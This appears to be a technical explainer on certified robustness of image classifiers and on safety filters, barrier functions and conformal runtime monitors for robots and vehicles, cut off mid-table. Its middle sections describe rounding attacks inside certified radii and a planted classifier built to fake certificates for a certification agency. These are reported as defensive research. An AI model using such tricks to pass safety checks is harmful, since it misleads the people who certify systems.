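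The chance that a certificate or one later prediction is wrong is at most 0.2%, the sum of their two failure rates. This bound holds even if the two errors are related. It grows with every further prediction, so an attacker who submits a thousand altered images could get one wrong label on average even if the certificate is right. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) also adds two failure rates, but within a single certificate. It uses one vote to choose a noise level for the image and another to choose the label, and allows each vote half of the total failure rate.

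An attacker can more easily make the classifier abstain than change its label. Just inside the certified radius, the top label may have barely more than half the probability, and a vote over too few noisy copies of the image can't establish that it leads. The certificate rules out a different label there but not an abstention. Even without an attacker, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of photographs when it used 100 copies per prediction, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

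They suggest tightening here too, by certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear lead. In the example with radius 1.91, certifying only 1.78 guarantees that the top label has at least 60% of the probability everywhere inside. With 1,000 copies per prediction, the classifier would abstain at most about once in a thousand predictions within that radius.

### Attacks inside the radius

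Rounding errors, which invalidated some results of exact verifiers, can also make a certified radius too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for changes that lie within the computed radius and still alter the label. Their attack finds the direction in which another label is nearest and moves the image that way by exactly the computed radius. It then tries thousands of tiny variations in the last digits of the change. Unlike Jia and Rinard's attack, it works on unaltered test images.

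The researchers used two threat models. In the weak one, an attack counts if the length of the change to the image, computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, is within the radius. The strong one requires the true length to be within the radius, so rounding in the length calculation cannot help the attack.

| Type of model and certificate | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
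| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of handwritten digits, exact formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, mixed-integer verifier | 15.83% | not tested |
| The same with only positive weights | 60.76% | not tested |
| Smoothed network, randomized smoothing | 0.05% to 21.11% | not tested |

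These rates should all be 0%, apart from the small failure rate that smoothing allows, but most of the violations on linear classifiers have no practical importance. In one example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change had a length of 333.6087764918924. Subtracting a small constant from every radius would stop such cases, but Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier with extreme inputs whose rounding error reached about 1,000. They instead recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding error through the calculation and returns the lowest radius consistent with it. This reduced the success rate on random linear classifiers to 0% in both threat models.

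The result for smoothing is less convincing. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) could not reproduce it and raises two objections to the attack's design. Jin and colleagues took the majority label among noisy copies as the smoothed classifier's label, without checking whether its lead could be due to chance. They also tried many variations of each image, which made a false success more likely.

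Suppose the correct label has a true probability of 60% at every point the attack tries. A majority vote over 100 copies will still be wrong about 1.7% of the time, so 1,000 variations should produce about 17 apparent successes. With 10,000 copies there would be practically none. The published rates follow this pattern. At the highest noise level, the success rate fell from 21.11% with 100 copies to 4.79% with 10,000. Using more copies would not reduce rounding errors like that, so sampling luck probably explains much of the result. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the failure rate that smoothing allows.

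### A false certificate and a sound procedure

Voráček and Hein found a rounding problem in smoothing that can produce much larger errors. Their example classifies a single pixel value x by testing whether (x − a) + a equals x in floating-point arithmetic, where a is 210/255. When a computer adds noise to a, it rounds the result, so only some numbers can come out. The test checks approximately whether x is one of them. Every noisy copy of a passes, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do.

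With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, as in the worked example. But the smoothed classifier gives a different label to 0, which is inside that radius at a distance of 0.82. The proof relies on the noise clouds of nearby images overlapping, but in floating-point arithmetic they can have almost no numbers in common.

The same trick works on photographs. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that got a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, even though a change of length 1 or less was enough to alter the label of each one. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to cheat a certification agency whose test images it knows, much as carmakers cheated on diesel emissions tests. Adding a small safety margin to the radius would not prevent this.

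Their repair gives the network only pixel values rounded to the usual steps of 1/255. The program draws each rounded noisy value directly from a table of probabilities, which it calculates in advance as precisely as necessary, rather than adding noise and then rounding. The draw uses random whole numbers, so it needs no floating-point addition. Rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificate, because the theorem holds for any function, including the one the machine actually computes. As with exact verifiers, though, the certificate may not carry over to different hardware.

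If all images share the same noise, the sound procedure takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. Each certificate remains valid, but failures are no longer independent across images. With fresh noise for every image, the time rises to 31.70 seconds. On ordinary classifiers, the certified accuracies barely differ from those of the standard procedure, so Voráček and Hein found no sign that earlier results were substantially wrong. For the planted one-pixel classifier, the sound procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which correctly excludes the point at 0.82.

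### How many photographs get a certificate

The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues sampled its test photographs and certified 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. More noise allows larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognise. Their classifier for radius 3.0 correctly labelled only 44% of unaltered photographs.

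Later methods do better, mainly because their networks handle noise better. Carlini and colleagues introduced one of the most successful in 2022. It cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still lists it among the top methods, with 54.3% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports new records on ImageNet after training the classifier to tolerate the diffusion model's mistakes, so the best result is probably somewhat higher.

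*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that do not use diffusion models. The highest accuracy at radius 1.0 is 50.1%, from the 2025 method UCAN. The paper's own method reaches 46.5% and takes 10.8 seconds per photograph instead of about two minutes. But it samples from an approximate formula instead of from the network's outputs on noisy copies, so the confidence limit covers sampling error but not approximation error, which may be large. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certifies 8.4% of images at radius 0, while the approximate method certifies 85.4%.

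A radius can also be certified without sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduces a network whose output changes by at most a known multiple of the change in its input. Dividing the top label's lead by that multiple gives a radius with no failure rate. The largest model, with 2 billion parameters, certifies 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1.0, so removing the 0.1% failure rate currently reduces certified accuracy by more than half. Rounding still matters in principle, but Voráček and Hein expect its effect to be very small because these networks hardly amplify errors.

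### What pixel distance leaves out

The radius limits the distance between two images, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes in pixel values. When the distance is calculated with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. The distance is a **proxy**, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, which is whether the two images show the same thing.

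A certified radius does not cover many ordinary changes to an image. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Brightening all of them by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves the image by 1.52. A certificate with radius 1.0 does not cover that change, and the maximum radius of 1.91 in the worked example does not cover two steps. A sticker of 50 × 50 pixels that changes each value by about 0.3 moves the image by 26. Rotating the camera slightly or photographing the object at dusk can move the image far outside any radius in these experiments, although a person would give it the same label.

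Voráček and Hein mention other distances, such as those based on human perception or on how far brightness has to move across the image. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) does not apply to these distances, so each needs its own certificate.

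## Keeping a moving system inside a safe set

A robot's errors carry over because each movement starts where the last one ended, whereas a wrong label for one photograph has no effect on the next. A robot 10 cm from a wall may be within its limit but moving too fast to stop before hitting it. A requirement for a moving system therefore has to restrict how the system moves while it is still within its limit.

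Control engineers often keep a system inside a safe set by using a **control barrier function**, a function h of the system's state (for a robot, its position and speed) that is negative in every state the requirement forbids. The safe set consists of the states where h is zero or positive. It is **forward invariant** if a system that starts anywhere inside it never leaves, so the threshold h ≥ 0 is met at every later moment.

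One way to achieve it is never to let h fall, but then a robot could never approach anything. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, use a more permissive condition, which in its simplest form is

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the limit h may fall quickly, near the limit only slowly, and at h = 0 not at all. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, which never reaches zero.

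A runtime monitor called a safety filter enforces the condition. It checks each action that the main controller proposes and, if the action would make h fall too fast, substitutes the closest action that satisfies the condition. For many machines, finding that substitute is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. The main controller can be anything, including an unverified neural network.

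### A robot and a line on the floor

Suppose a robot drives toward a wall and must not cross a line on the floor in front of it. Let x be its distance from the line in metres, and let h = x. The motor sets a velocity u, which is negative when the robot drives toward the line. A disturbance d, such as a slope or a slipping wheel, adds up to 0.1 m/s in either direction:

ẋ = u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.1

The filter ignores the disturbance d and enforces u ≥ −αx with α = 2 per second. The robot can approach the line at up to 2 m/s when it is 1 m away and up to 0.2 m/s when it is 10 cm away. The filter doesn't slow a robot approaching at 1 m/s until it is 0.5 m from the line. After that, if there is no disturbance, each halving of the remaining distance takes at least about 0.35 seconds, so the robot never crosses the line.

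The disturbance can push it across. At the line the filter only requires the robot to stop, so d can still move it forward at 0.1 m/s. Past the line x is negative, and the filter makes the robot back up. At x = −0.05 it requires u ≥ 0.1, which cancels the worst disturbance. The robot can therefore pass the line by at most 0.1/2 = 0.05 m. To prove this, let y = x + 0.05. Then

ẏ = u + d ≥ −2x − 0.1 = −2(x + 0.05) = −2y

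so y satisfies the barrier condition exactly and never becomes negative.

A margin of 5 cm restores the original guarantee. If the filter enforces u ≥ −2(x − 0.05), then ẋ ≥ −2x + 0.1 − 0.1 = −2x, and the robot never crosses the line. But the robot may have to stop short of the line. It can get no closer than 5 cm with no disturbance, and no closer than 10 cm with a steady disturbance of 0.1 m/s away from the line.

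An error of ε in the velocity reduces the distance margin by ε/α, so a larger α makes the error matter less. An error in the measured distance reduces the margin by its full size, whatever α is. A larger α also makes the robot brake later and harder. From 1 m/s, it has to slow down at 2 m/s² when α is 2 and at 10 m/s², about the acceleration of gravity, when α is 10.

Xu and colleagues prove that other systems behave in a similar way. If a small disturbance fades to nothing at the edge of the safe set, the set stays forward invariant. If the disturbance does not fade but is small enough, the system may leave the safe set, but it stays in, or returns toward, a slightly larger set

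h ≥ −γ(D)

where D is the largest disturbance and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. For the robot, γ(D) is D/2. The theorem shows that such a function exists but does not give its value, so an engineer still has to calculate it for each machine. It also needs the barrier condition to hold in a region around the safe set, because that is what brings the system back.

Control engineers call this kind of guarantee **input-to-state safety**, meaning that a bounded disturbance enlarges the safe set by a bounded, predictable amount. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) contrasts it with designing the filter for the worst disturbance, as the 5 cm margin does. Input-to-state safety usually sacrifices less performance but tends to allow small violations. These are acceptable when the states with h between −ε/α and 0 are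 not catastrophic, according to *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023). For example, 5 cm of overshoot does no harm if the wall is half a metre behind the line, but the robot needs the margin if the wall is only 3 cm behind it.

### Two conditions that differ after the first slip

Digital controllers act in steps, so engineers also write barrier conditions from one step to the next. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, give two versions. With hₖ as the value of h at step k, the yes-or-no condition is

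if hₖ ≥ 0, then hₖ₊₁ ≥ 0

and the proportional condition is

hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − α)hₖ

where α is now a fraction between 0 and 1. A system that meets either condition exactly never leaves the safe set. The proportional condition is stricter inside the set. With α = 0.1, a robot 1 m from the line may advance only 10 cm in the next step, while the yes-or-no condition lets it go all the way to the line.

Suppose the system meets each condition only to within an error ε per step. Under the yes-or-no condition, h₁ can be −ε. But the condition applies only when h is zero or positive, so it no longer restricts the system, and h could be −2ε or −1,000ε at the next step.

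The proportional condition becomes hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − α)hₖ − ε. Adding ε/α to both sides gives

hₖ₊₁ + ε/α ≥ (1 − α)(hₖ + ε/α)

If hₖ ≥ −ε/α at one step, the same bound holds at the next. A system that starts in the safe set therefore keeps h ≥ −ε/α at every step. With α = 0.1 and an error of 1 mm per step, the worst violation is 1 mm after one step and 6.5 mm after ten, and it never exceeds 10 mm. If the errors stop, the violation halves about every seven steps.

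This works only if the proportional condition also holds where h is negative. If an engineer enforces it only inside the safe set, the guarantee ends as soon as the system leaves the set, as it does with the yes-or-no condition.

A margin can protect the yes-or-no condition too. If the filter requires the next h to be at least ε instead of 0, errors of up to ε never take the system out of the safe set. But a single larger error may take it out, and nothing limits what happens next. Under the proportional condition, one unexpected error of 1 cm causes a violation of at most about 1 cm, which then shrinks toward zero.

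### Sampling and delay

The robot's filter also works in steps. If it measures the distance x every T seconds and keeps the same limit on u until the next measurement, the distance after one step is at least (1 − 2T)x − 0.1T. This is the proportional condition with 2T in place of α and an error of 0.1T per step, so the robot can pass the line by at most 0.1T/(2T) = 0.05 m, as before.

The calculation holds only while 2T is at most 1, so the robot needs a measurement at least every half second. If measurements come every 0.75 seconds, a robot 0.5 m from the line is allowed to drive at 1 m/s until the next one, which puts it 0.25 m past the line even without any disturbance.

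A short delay does little harm here because the robot moves slowly near the line, so an old reading is only slightly wrong. Suppose the filter runs continuously on readings that are τ seconds old, and that y = x + 0.05 shrinks at a relative rate of at most λ. The old value of y is then at most e^(λτ) times the current one, so the filter lets y shrink at a relative rate of at most 2e^(λτ). This bound matches the assumed one if λ = 2e^(λτ), which has a solution for delays of up to 1/(2e), or about 0.18 seconds. Up to that delay, a robot that starts from rest still passes the line by at most 5 cm.

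With a delay of 0.5 seconds, a robot driving at 1 m/s reaches the line before the filter begins to slow it, and it stops 25 cm past the line. The result for short delays also requires a stationary line. It does not hold for a person walking toward the robot, because the person does not slow down as they get closer.

Raising α to 10 would reduce the overshoot from 5 cm to 1 cm. But the robot would then need a measurement at least every 0.1 seconds, and the delay could be at most 0.037 seconds.

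### When the function or the model is learned

Distance alone works as a barrier function only because this robot can change its velocity instantly. A heavier robot that is 10 cm from the line, moving toward it at 1 m/s and able to brake at 2 m/s², needs 25 cm to stop. Luo and Ma call such states irrecoverable because they are within the limits but no action can prevent a later violation. The heavier robot's barrier function must be negative in these states, so it has to depend on speed as well as distance.

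Finding such a function by hand is difficult for complicated machines. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys methods that train a neural network as the barrier function, often together with the controller. Some methods also learn the dynamics, which describe how the machine responds to its controls. A learned barrier function may violate the barrier condition in some states, and learned dynamics may predict the wrong movement.

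Luo and Ma tested CRABS, a method that learns the dynamics, the barrier function h and the controller. It starts with a controller that is safe but achieves little, and repeatedly improves all three. Several neural networks each predict the next state, and an action counts as safe only if h is non-negative at every predicted state. If none of the exploratory actions it tries is safe, CRABS uses the controller's own action, which the barrier function is supposed to have certified as safe.

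Luo and Ma ran CRABS and four other learning methods four times on each of four simulated tasks, which used a pendulum or a pole on a cart. In three of the tasks, the best rewards lay close to a safety limit. In one of these, the reward grew as the cart moved away from the centre, but the pole had to stay within about 11° of vertical. CRABS never broke a limit, even during training. The other methods needed many violations to learn, with at least 80 unsafe runs even on the simple pendulum. Two of them had also received 40,000 steps of earlier data, including unsafe runs that did not count toward their totals. When a handwritten barrier function replaced the learned one, CRABS earned little reward and had many violations.

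These results do not prove that CRABS is safe, and Luo and Ma state that they offer no formal guarantee. The tasks had only two to four state variables. The program's search for states that break the barrier condition may miss some, and all the prediction networks may be wrong about the same state. CRABS also uses the yes-or-no condition, so if one wrong prediction takes the system out of the safe set, the barrier function no longer limits what follows.

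Tightening can allow for prediction errors if their size is known. It uses a **Lipschitz constant** L, a limit on how fast a function can change: when the state changes by some amount, h changes by at most L times that amount. If the learned dynamics misjudge the state's rate of change by at most e, the predicted ḣ is wrong by at most Le. The filter can then require

predicted ḣ ≥ −αh + Le

Capone and colleagues do this with a statistical model that estimates its own error at each state. The error limits hold for all states at once with a probability chosen in advance. If a permitted action exists in every state, the system stays in the safe set with at least that probability. Like the certified radius of an image, this threshold holds unless the estimate behind it is wrong. The error limits also rely on an assumption about how complicated the true dynamics can be.

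A developer must also show that a learned barrier function satisfies its condition in every state, although a program can test only finitely many. The condition is that q = ḣ + αh is at least 0. Suppose q changes by at most 5 per unit of distance and every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point. If q is at least 0.05 at every grid point, it is at least 0 everywhere. If q is only known to be at least 0 at the grid points, it could be as low as −0.05 between them. With α = 2, h could then fall as low as −0.025, but no lower if the grid also covers the states outside the safe set where h is at least −0.025.

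The grid quickly becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. At this spacing, covering a range of length 1 in each variable takes 50 points for one variable, 2,500 for two and about 10¹⁷ for ten.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, avoid this problem for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state. In their traffic model, for example, more cars on one stretch of road now never lead to fewer cars anywhere later. If the only danger is that some quantity becomes too large, the worst state in any box is its top corner. The method therefore divides the states into boxes and runs a simulator only from their corners, without needing a Lipschitz constant. On a model of interacting animal populations, it compared as follows with an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants:

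| State variables | Lipschitz-based method | Monotone method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 seconds, 1 million samples | 5.2 seconds, 9 samples |
| 3 | no result in 12 hours, 64 million samples | 6.2 seconds, 10 samples |
| 100 | out of memory | 10.1 seconds, 107 samples |

The largest system that Alavi and colleagues certified is a network of 13,659 oscillators based on a power-grid test case. Certifying it took 13,666 samples and about 13 minutes. But the method does not guarantee a low sample count. A traffic model with only two state variables needed 103,000 boxes when the method looked one step ahead. A system with 1,000 variables needed about 151,000 samples when the method looked 50,000 steps ahead.

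Such a certificate is a proof about the simulator under every disturbance within the stated range. It uses a function B that is at least η in every unsafe state, and a yes-or-no condition on B. If B has stayed at or below a lower limit δ for a given number of steps, it must also be at or below δ at the next step. The gap between δ and η is a margin. If the real system differs slightly from the simulator, B might exceed δ once without reaching η, but the certificate does not limit what happens after that. Because a network that almost satisfies the condition is not a certificate, training has to continue until its measure of error is exactly zero.

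### When no permitted action is left

A filter can guarantee safety only if at least one available action satisfies its condition. Suppose the wall robot's model of its velocity may be wrong by up to 1 m/s, and the robot can reverse at no more than 0.5 m/s. To allow for the error, the filter has to enforce u ≥ −2x + 1. Closer than 25 cm to the line, this requires reversing faster than 0.5 m/s, so no available action satisfies the condition and the filter is called infeasible. A larger allowance protects the robot against larger model errors but makes infeasibility more likely.

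Capone and colleagues have the program update its model whenever the filter has no permitted action. The program picks the action that would raise h fastest if the model's errors were as favourable as possible, then updates the model with the result. They prove that, with high probability, the filter finds a permitted action again before the system reaches the edge of the safe set. The proof assumes that a suitable action exists and that the program collects data fast enough.

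In a cruise control simulation that started with almost no knowledge of the car, the filter was often infeasible at first but recovered after about 6 seconds, and h never became negative. But the program took a measurement every 0.00001 seconds, faster than many real machines allow. At lower measurement rates, it failed in some of 100 simulations, though less often than a version that explored with random actions.

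Another common fix is a slack variable, which lets the filter violate its condition as little as possible when no action satisfies it. The filter then penalizes crossing the threshold instead of forbidding it, and the size of the violation depends on what the system does next. Freire and colleagues simulated two systems in which an earlier filter that did not account for disturbances needed a slack variable.

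The simpler system is a mass on a line that has to stay within 0.8 m of the centre and below 1.5 m/s. The main controller's target is 1 m, which is beyond the limit. The filter can accelerate the mass by up to 20 m/s², and a disturbance can add up to 2 m/s² in either direction. The earlier filter exceeded the limits only slightly on this system. The other system is an upright pendulum that must stay within 12° of vertical while its controller swings it 10° to either side. The earlier filter worked well for about 6.5 seconds, but then the disturbance made the slack variable jump, and the pendulum went out of control and passed 12°.

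Freire and colleagues' new filters kept both systems within their limits and never needed the slack variable. They rely on a backup controller that can bring the system to a nearby resting point and hold it there. The *dynamic safety margin* measures how much room would be left if the backup controller took over now and the worst disturbance followed. The filter chooses the action and moves the resting point to keep this margin from becoming negative. The backup controller's action always meets this requirement, so at least one permitted action remains as long as the disturbance stays within its assumed limit.

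One of the new filters predicts the path that the system would take under the backup controller and surrounds it with a tube that contains every disturbed path. After t seconds, the tube's radius is

(b/c)(1 − e^(−ct))D

where D is the largest disturbance, b is how strongly it acts, and c is how quickly the backup controller pulls neighbouring paths together. For the wall robot, with b = 1, c = 2 and D = 0.1, the tube widens toward a radius of 0.05 m, the same 5 cm as before. The other new filter uses an energy-like function instead of predicted paths, which takes less computing.

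### The price of caution

The earlier filter performed best on the moving mass but broke the limits. The energy-based filter reached its final position more slowly. The path-predicting filter was nearly as fast as the earlier one but stopped further from the limit than the energy-based filter. Freire and colleagues attribute this larger gap to the shape of the tube, which includes some disturbed paths that cannot occur. A more accurate tube would let the mass get closer to the limit with the same guarantee.

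CRABS also earned less reward than an ordinary learning method with no protection against violations, which scored highest on both cart tasks. The certified region was small at first because the dynamics were uncertain, and it grew as CRABS collected data. A better model can therefore recover some of the lost performance without weakening the requirement.

A filter can also stop a system from finishing its task. Dawson and colleagues describe a deadlock in which no safe direction leads closer to the goal. For example, a robot may get stuck in front of a shelf that stands between it and its destination, because going around the shelf would first mean moving away from the goal. The robot meets its safety requirement the whole time, but someone has to move it.

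## A runtime monitor that reports how close a system came

A safety filter checks one action at a time, but many requirements concern a whole stretch of operation. For example, a car that drifts toward the edge of its lane may have to return to the middle within five seconds. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) presents a runtime monitor that predicts, partway through a run, whether the system will later break such a rule. The monitor predicts the margin for the whole run and checks whether it is larger than the likely prediction error. Unlike a safety filter, it doesn't change the system's actions. The paper tests the monitor on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft and a simulated self-driving car.

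### From a rule to a number

Engineers can write such rules in **signal temporal logic** (STL), a formal language that combines inequalities about measured quantities with "and", "or", "not" and time windows. "For the next 3 seconds, stay at least 2 metres away" becomes

always, from 0 to 3 seconds: distance ≥ 2

The **robustness value** of this rule is the smallest margin along the run. Suppose a robot measures its distance from a person once a second and gets 3.1, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.4 m. The margins are 1.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 m, so the robustness value is 0.2 m.

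Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, worked out such values for a closely related logic. The value of a longer rule comes from the values of its parts:

| Rule | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| distance ≥ 2 | distance minus 2 |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
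| always A | the smallest value of A in the time window |
| eventually A | the largest value of A in the time window |

With the same readings, "at some point in the next 3 seconds, be at least 3 m away" has the value 0.1, because the largest distance is 3.1 m. Joining the two rules with "and" gives 0.1, and joining them with "or" gives 0.2.

A yes-or-no monitor reports only whether the robot kept to the 2 m rule. It doesn't distinguish a closest approach of 2.01 m from one of 20 m, or one of 1.99 m from a collision. If the robustness value falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3 m over three shifts, the yes-or-no monitor shows three passes, but an engineer who sees the values can look for the cause before the robot breaks the rule.

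The robustness value depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that comes as close as 1.9 m for a tenth of a second gets the same −0.1 as one that stays at 1.9 m throughout. If a rule limits both distance and speed, the value can also depend on the choice of units, because "and" compares a margin in metres with one in metres per second. Switching the speed to centimetres per second can change the value, though not its sign.

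A robustness value also does not measure how close a system came to missing a deadline. Suppose two robots must get at least 3 m away within 3 seconds. One crosses the 3 m line after 1 second and the other after 2.7 seconds, and both reach a maximum of 3.5 m within the 3 seconds. Both have a robustness value of 0.5 m, but a delay of 0.4 seconds would make the second robot break the rule. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) addresses this with a time margin, which measures how far such crossings can shift in time before the verdict changes.

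### Sensor errors and the gaps between readings

If the distance sensor can be off by 0.3 m, the robot with a measured value of 0.2 m has a true value between −0.1 and 0.5 m, so it may have broken the rule.

For this rule, an error of ε in the readings never changes the robustness value by more than ε, because the smallest of several numbers can't change by more than the largest change in any of them. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a more general result that if an error changes the margin on each inequality in a rule by at most a fixed multiple of the error, the same holds for the robustness value. Near the limit, however, an arbitrarily small error can reverse a yes-or-no verdict.

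The robustness value can understate how much error a run tolerates. In an example adapted from Fainekos and Pappas, a robot must always be in at least one of two overlapping zones on a warehouse floor, one from −2 to 1 m and the other from −1 to 2 m. The robot stands at 0, which is 1 m from the nearest edge of each zone, so the robustness value is 1, but the robot would have to move 2 m to leave both. The value is exact when a run satisfies a rule that contains only "and" and "always".

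The readings alone don't show how close the robot came between them. The robot measured a distance of 2.2 m to the person and, a second later, 2.4 m. If the distance can change by at most 1 m per second, it could have dropped as low as 1.8 m in between. If there is no limit on how fast the distance can change, the robot could have hit the person and backed away again.

Fainekos and Pappas close this gap with a limit on how much the measured quantity can change in one sampling step. If the robustness value of the readings is greater than that limit, the rule holds at every moment. At 1 m per second and ten readings a second, the distance can change by at most 0.1 m per step, so a robustness value of 0.2 m is enough. With one reading a second, the value would have to exceed 1 m. For a plain "always" rule, the value only has to exceed half the limit, because no moment is more than half a step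 from a reading. Any sensor error must be added to the required value.

In one example, a signal can change by at most 3 units per second, and a program samples it every 0.2 seconds. The rule requires that whenever the signal reaches 1.5, it drops to −1 or lower within a certain later time window. The samples give a robustness value of 0.7428, which is more than the 0.6 that the signal can move between samples, so the rule also holds for the continuous signal. If the program had sampled every 0.25 seconds, the signal could have moved 0.75 between samples, and a robustness value of 0.7428 would have been too small to guarantee that the rule holds for the continuous signal.

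Time windows also need a margin. A rule that something must always hold between seconds 1 and 2 is automatically satisfied if no reading falls in that interval. Fainekos and Pappas therefore lengthen the window for "always" rules by one sampling step at each end and shorten it by the same amount for "eventually" rules. They also require several readings per window.

### When the value is exactly zero

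If the closest reading is exactly 2 m, the robustness value is zero both for the rule "at least 2 m away", which the robot has kept, and for the rule "more than 2 m away", which it has broken. Fainekos and Pappas therefore leave zero undecided, while a positive value means that the run satisfies the rule and a negative value means that it breaks it. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the same result and also leaves zero undecided.

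Donzé and Maler count a robustness value of zero as satisfied. This fits the rule "at least 2 m away", but not its negation. Negating a rule reverses the sign of its robustness value, which leaves zero unchanged, so at exactly 2 m both "at least 2 m away" and "not at least 2 m away" would count as satisfied. Their main theorem also gives no protection at zero, because it only guarantees that a verdict survives errors smaller than the robustness value.

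A run can have a value of zero without being close to breaking the rule. For example, no run can break the rule "always at least 2 m away or at most 2 m away", but the run of a robot that stands at exactly 2 m has a value of zero. In practice the convention for zero matters little, because a measured distance rarely equals its limit exactly, and a monitor that allows for any error has to reject zero anyway.

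### Turning past errors into a margin

Lindemann and colleagues' monitor must report a result before the run ends, so a neural network predicts the rest of the run from what has happened so far. The monitor then calculates the robustness value of the observed and predicted parts together. A predicted value of 0.4 m is good evidence of safety only if predicted values rarely exceed the true value by 0.4 m or more.

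The monitor uses **conformal prediction**, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a margin. It needs **calibration data**, which are held-out examples for choosing a cutoff that respects a stated error rate. Here they are complete runs that the network did not see in training. With 99 calibration runs and an error rate of 5%, the procedure is:

1. Stop each calibration run at the same moment and let the network predict the rest. Subtract the true robustness value from the predicted one, so that a positive error means the prediction was too optimistic.
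2. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest as the cutoff C.
3. In a new run, declare the run safe only if the predicted value is greater than C.

If C is 0.3 m, a run with a predicted value of 0.4 m passes, but one with a predicted value of 0.25 m does not, even though the network predicts that it will follow the rule.

The 95th smallest error is the right cutoff because the new run's error and the 99 old ones are 100 draws from the same source. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest old one. In general, for K calibration runs and an error rate δ, the cutoff is the error with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 18 runs and a 5% error rate, the cutoff would be the 19th smallest of 18 errors, which doesn't exist, so the method needs at least 19 runs.

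This is tightening, as with the warehouse robot's 1.2 m rule, but the margin covers 95% of the errors instead of all of them. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the neural network. A badly trained network has larger errors, which raise C and make the monitor pass fewer runs, but the guarantee stays the same.

### What the 5% covers

If the calibration runs and the new run are drawn independently from the same conditions, there is at most a 5% chance that the monitor classifies the new run as safe and the run then breaks the rule.

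This bound means that at most 5% of all runs will be declared safe and then fail. It is easily mistaken for the stronger claim that at most 5% of the runs declared safe will fail. If the monitor declares only 100 of 1,000 runs safe, the bound still allows about 50 of those 100 to fail. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem is that a run satisfies the rule with 95% probability if its predicted value exceeds C, which sounds like a guarantee about each run that passes. But they note that their probabilities are unconditional, and the proof supports only the weaker claim.

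The 5% is also an average over all kinds of runs. If one flight in 20 takes place in strong wind, the monitor could be wrong about all of those flights and still meet its guarantee.

The average is also over the calibration data, because an unlucky set of runs can give a cutoff that is too low. With 99 runs, about one set in 20 gives a cutoff that new errors exceed more than 9% of the time. With the 5,680 runs that Lindemann and colleagues used for the F-16, that rate is almost certain to be between 4% and 6%.

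Finally, the guarantee covers one prediction, made at a moment chosen in advance. An operator would probably want a new prediction every second or so. Over ten predictions, the chance of at least one false "safe" could be as high as 50%, unless the monitor uses a stricter error rate for each.

### A fighter aircraft and a car

The simulated F-16 performs an automatic manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground, starting from a random speed, altitude and orientation. The rule requires it to stay at or above 750 m for the next 2 seconds. The network trained on 1,520 runs and received only the altitudes from the first 2.3 seconds of each run. In 100 test runs with an error rate of 5%, none of the runs that the monitor declared safe went on to break the rule. The prediction error stayed within the cutoff in 96 runs, close to the expected 95.

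Lindemann and colleagues tested two neural network controllers on a simulated car driving through a long 180-degree left turn. One controller was trained to imitate an expert, and the other uses a barrier function learned from expert demonstrations. For each controller they had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. The first rule limits the car's distance from the centre of the lane to 2.25 (presumably metres) after the first 10 seconds. The second rule requires that whenever the distance reaches 1.25, the car begins a 5-second stretch at 1.25 or less within 5 seconds.

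| Rule | Controller | False "safe" in 100 runs | Error within the cutoff |
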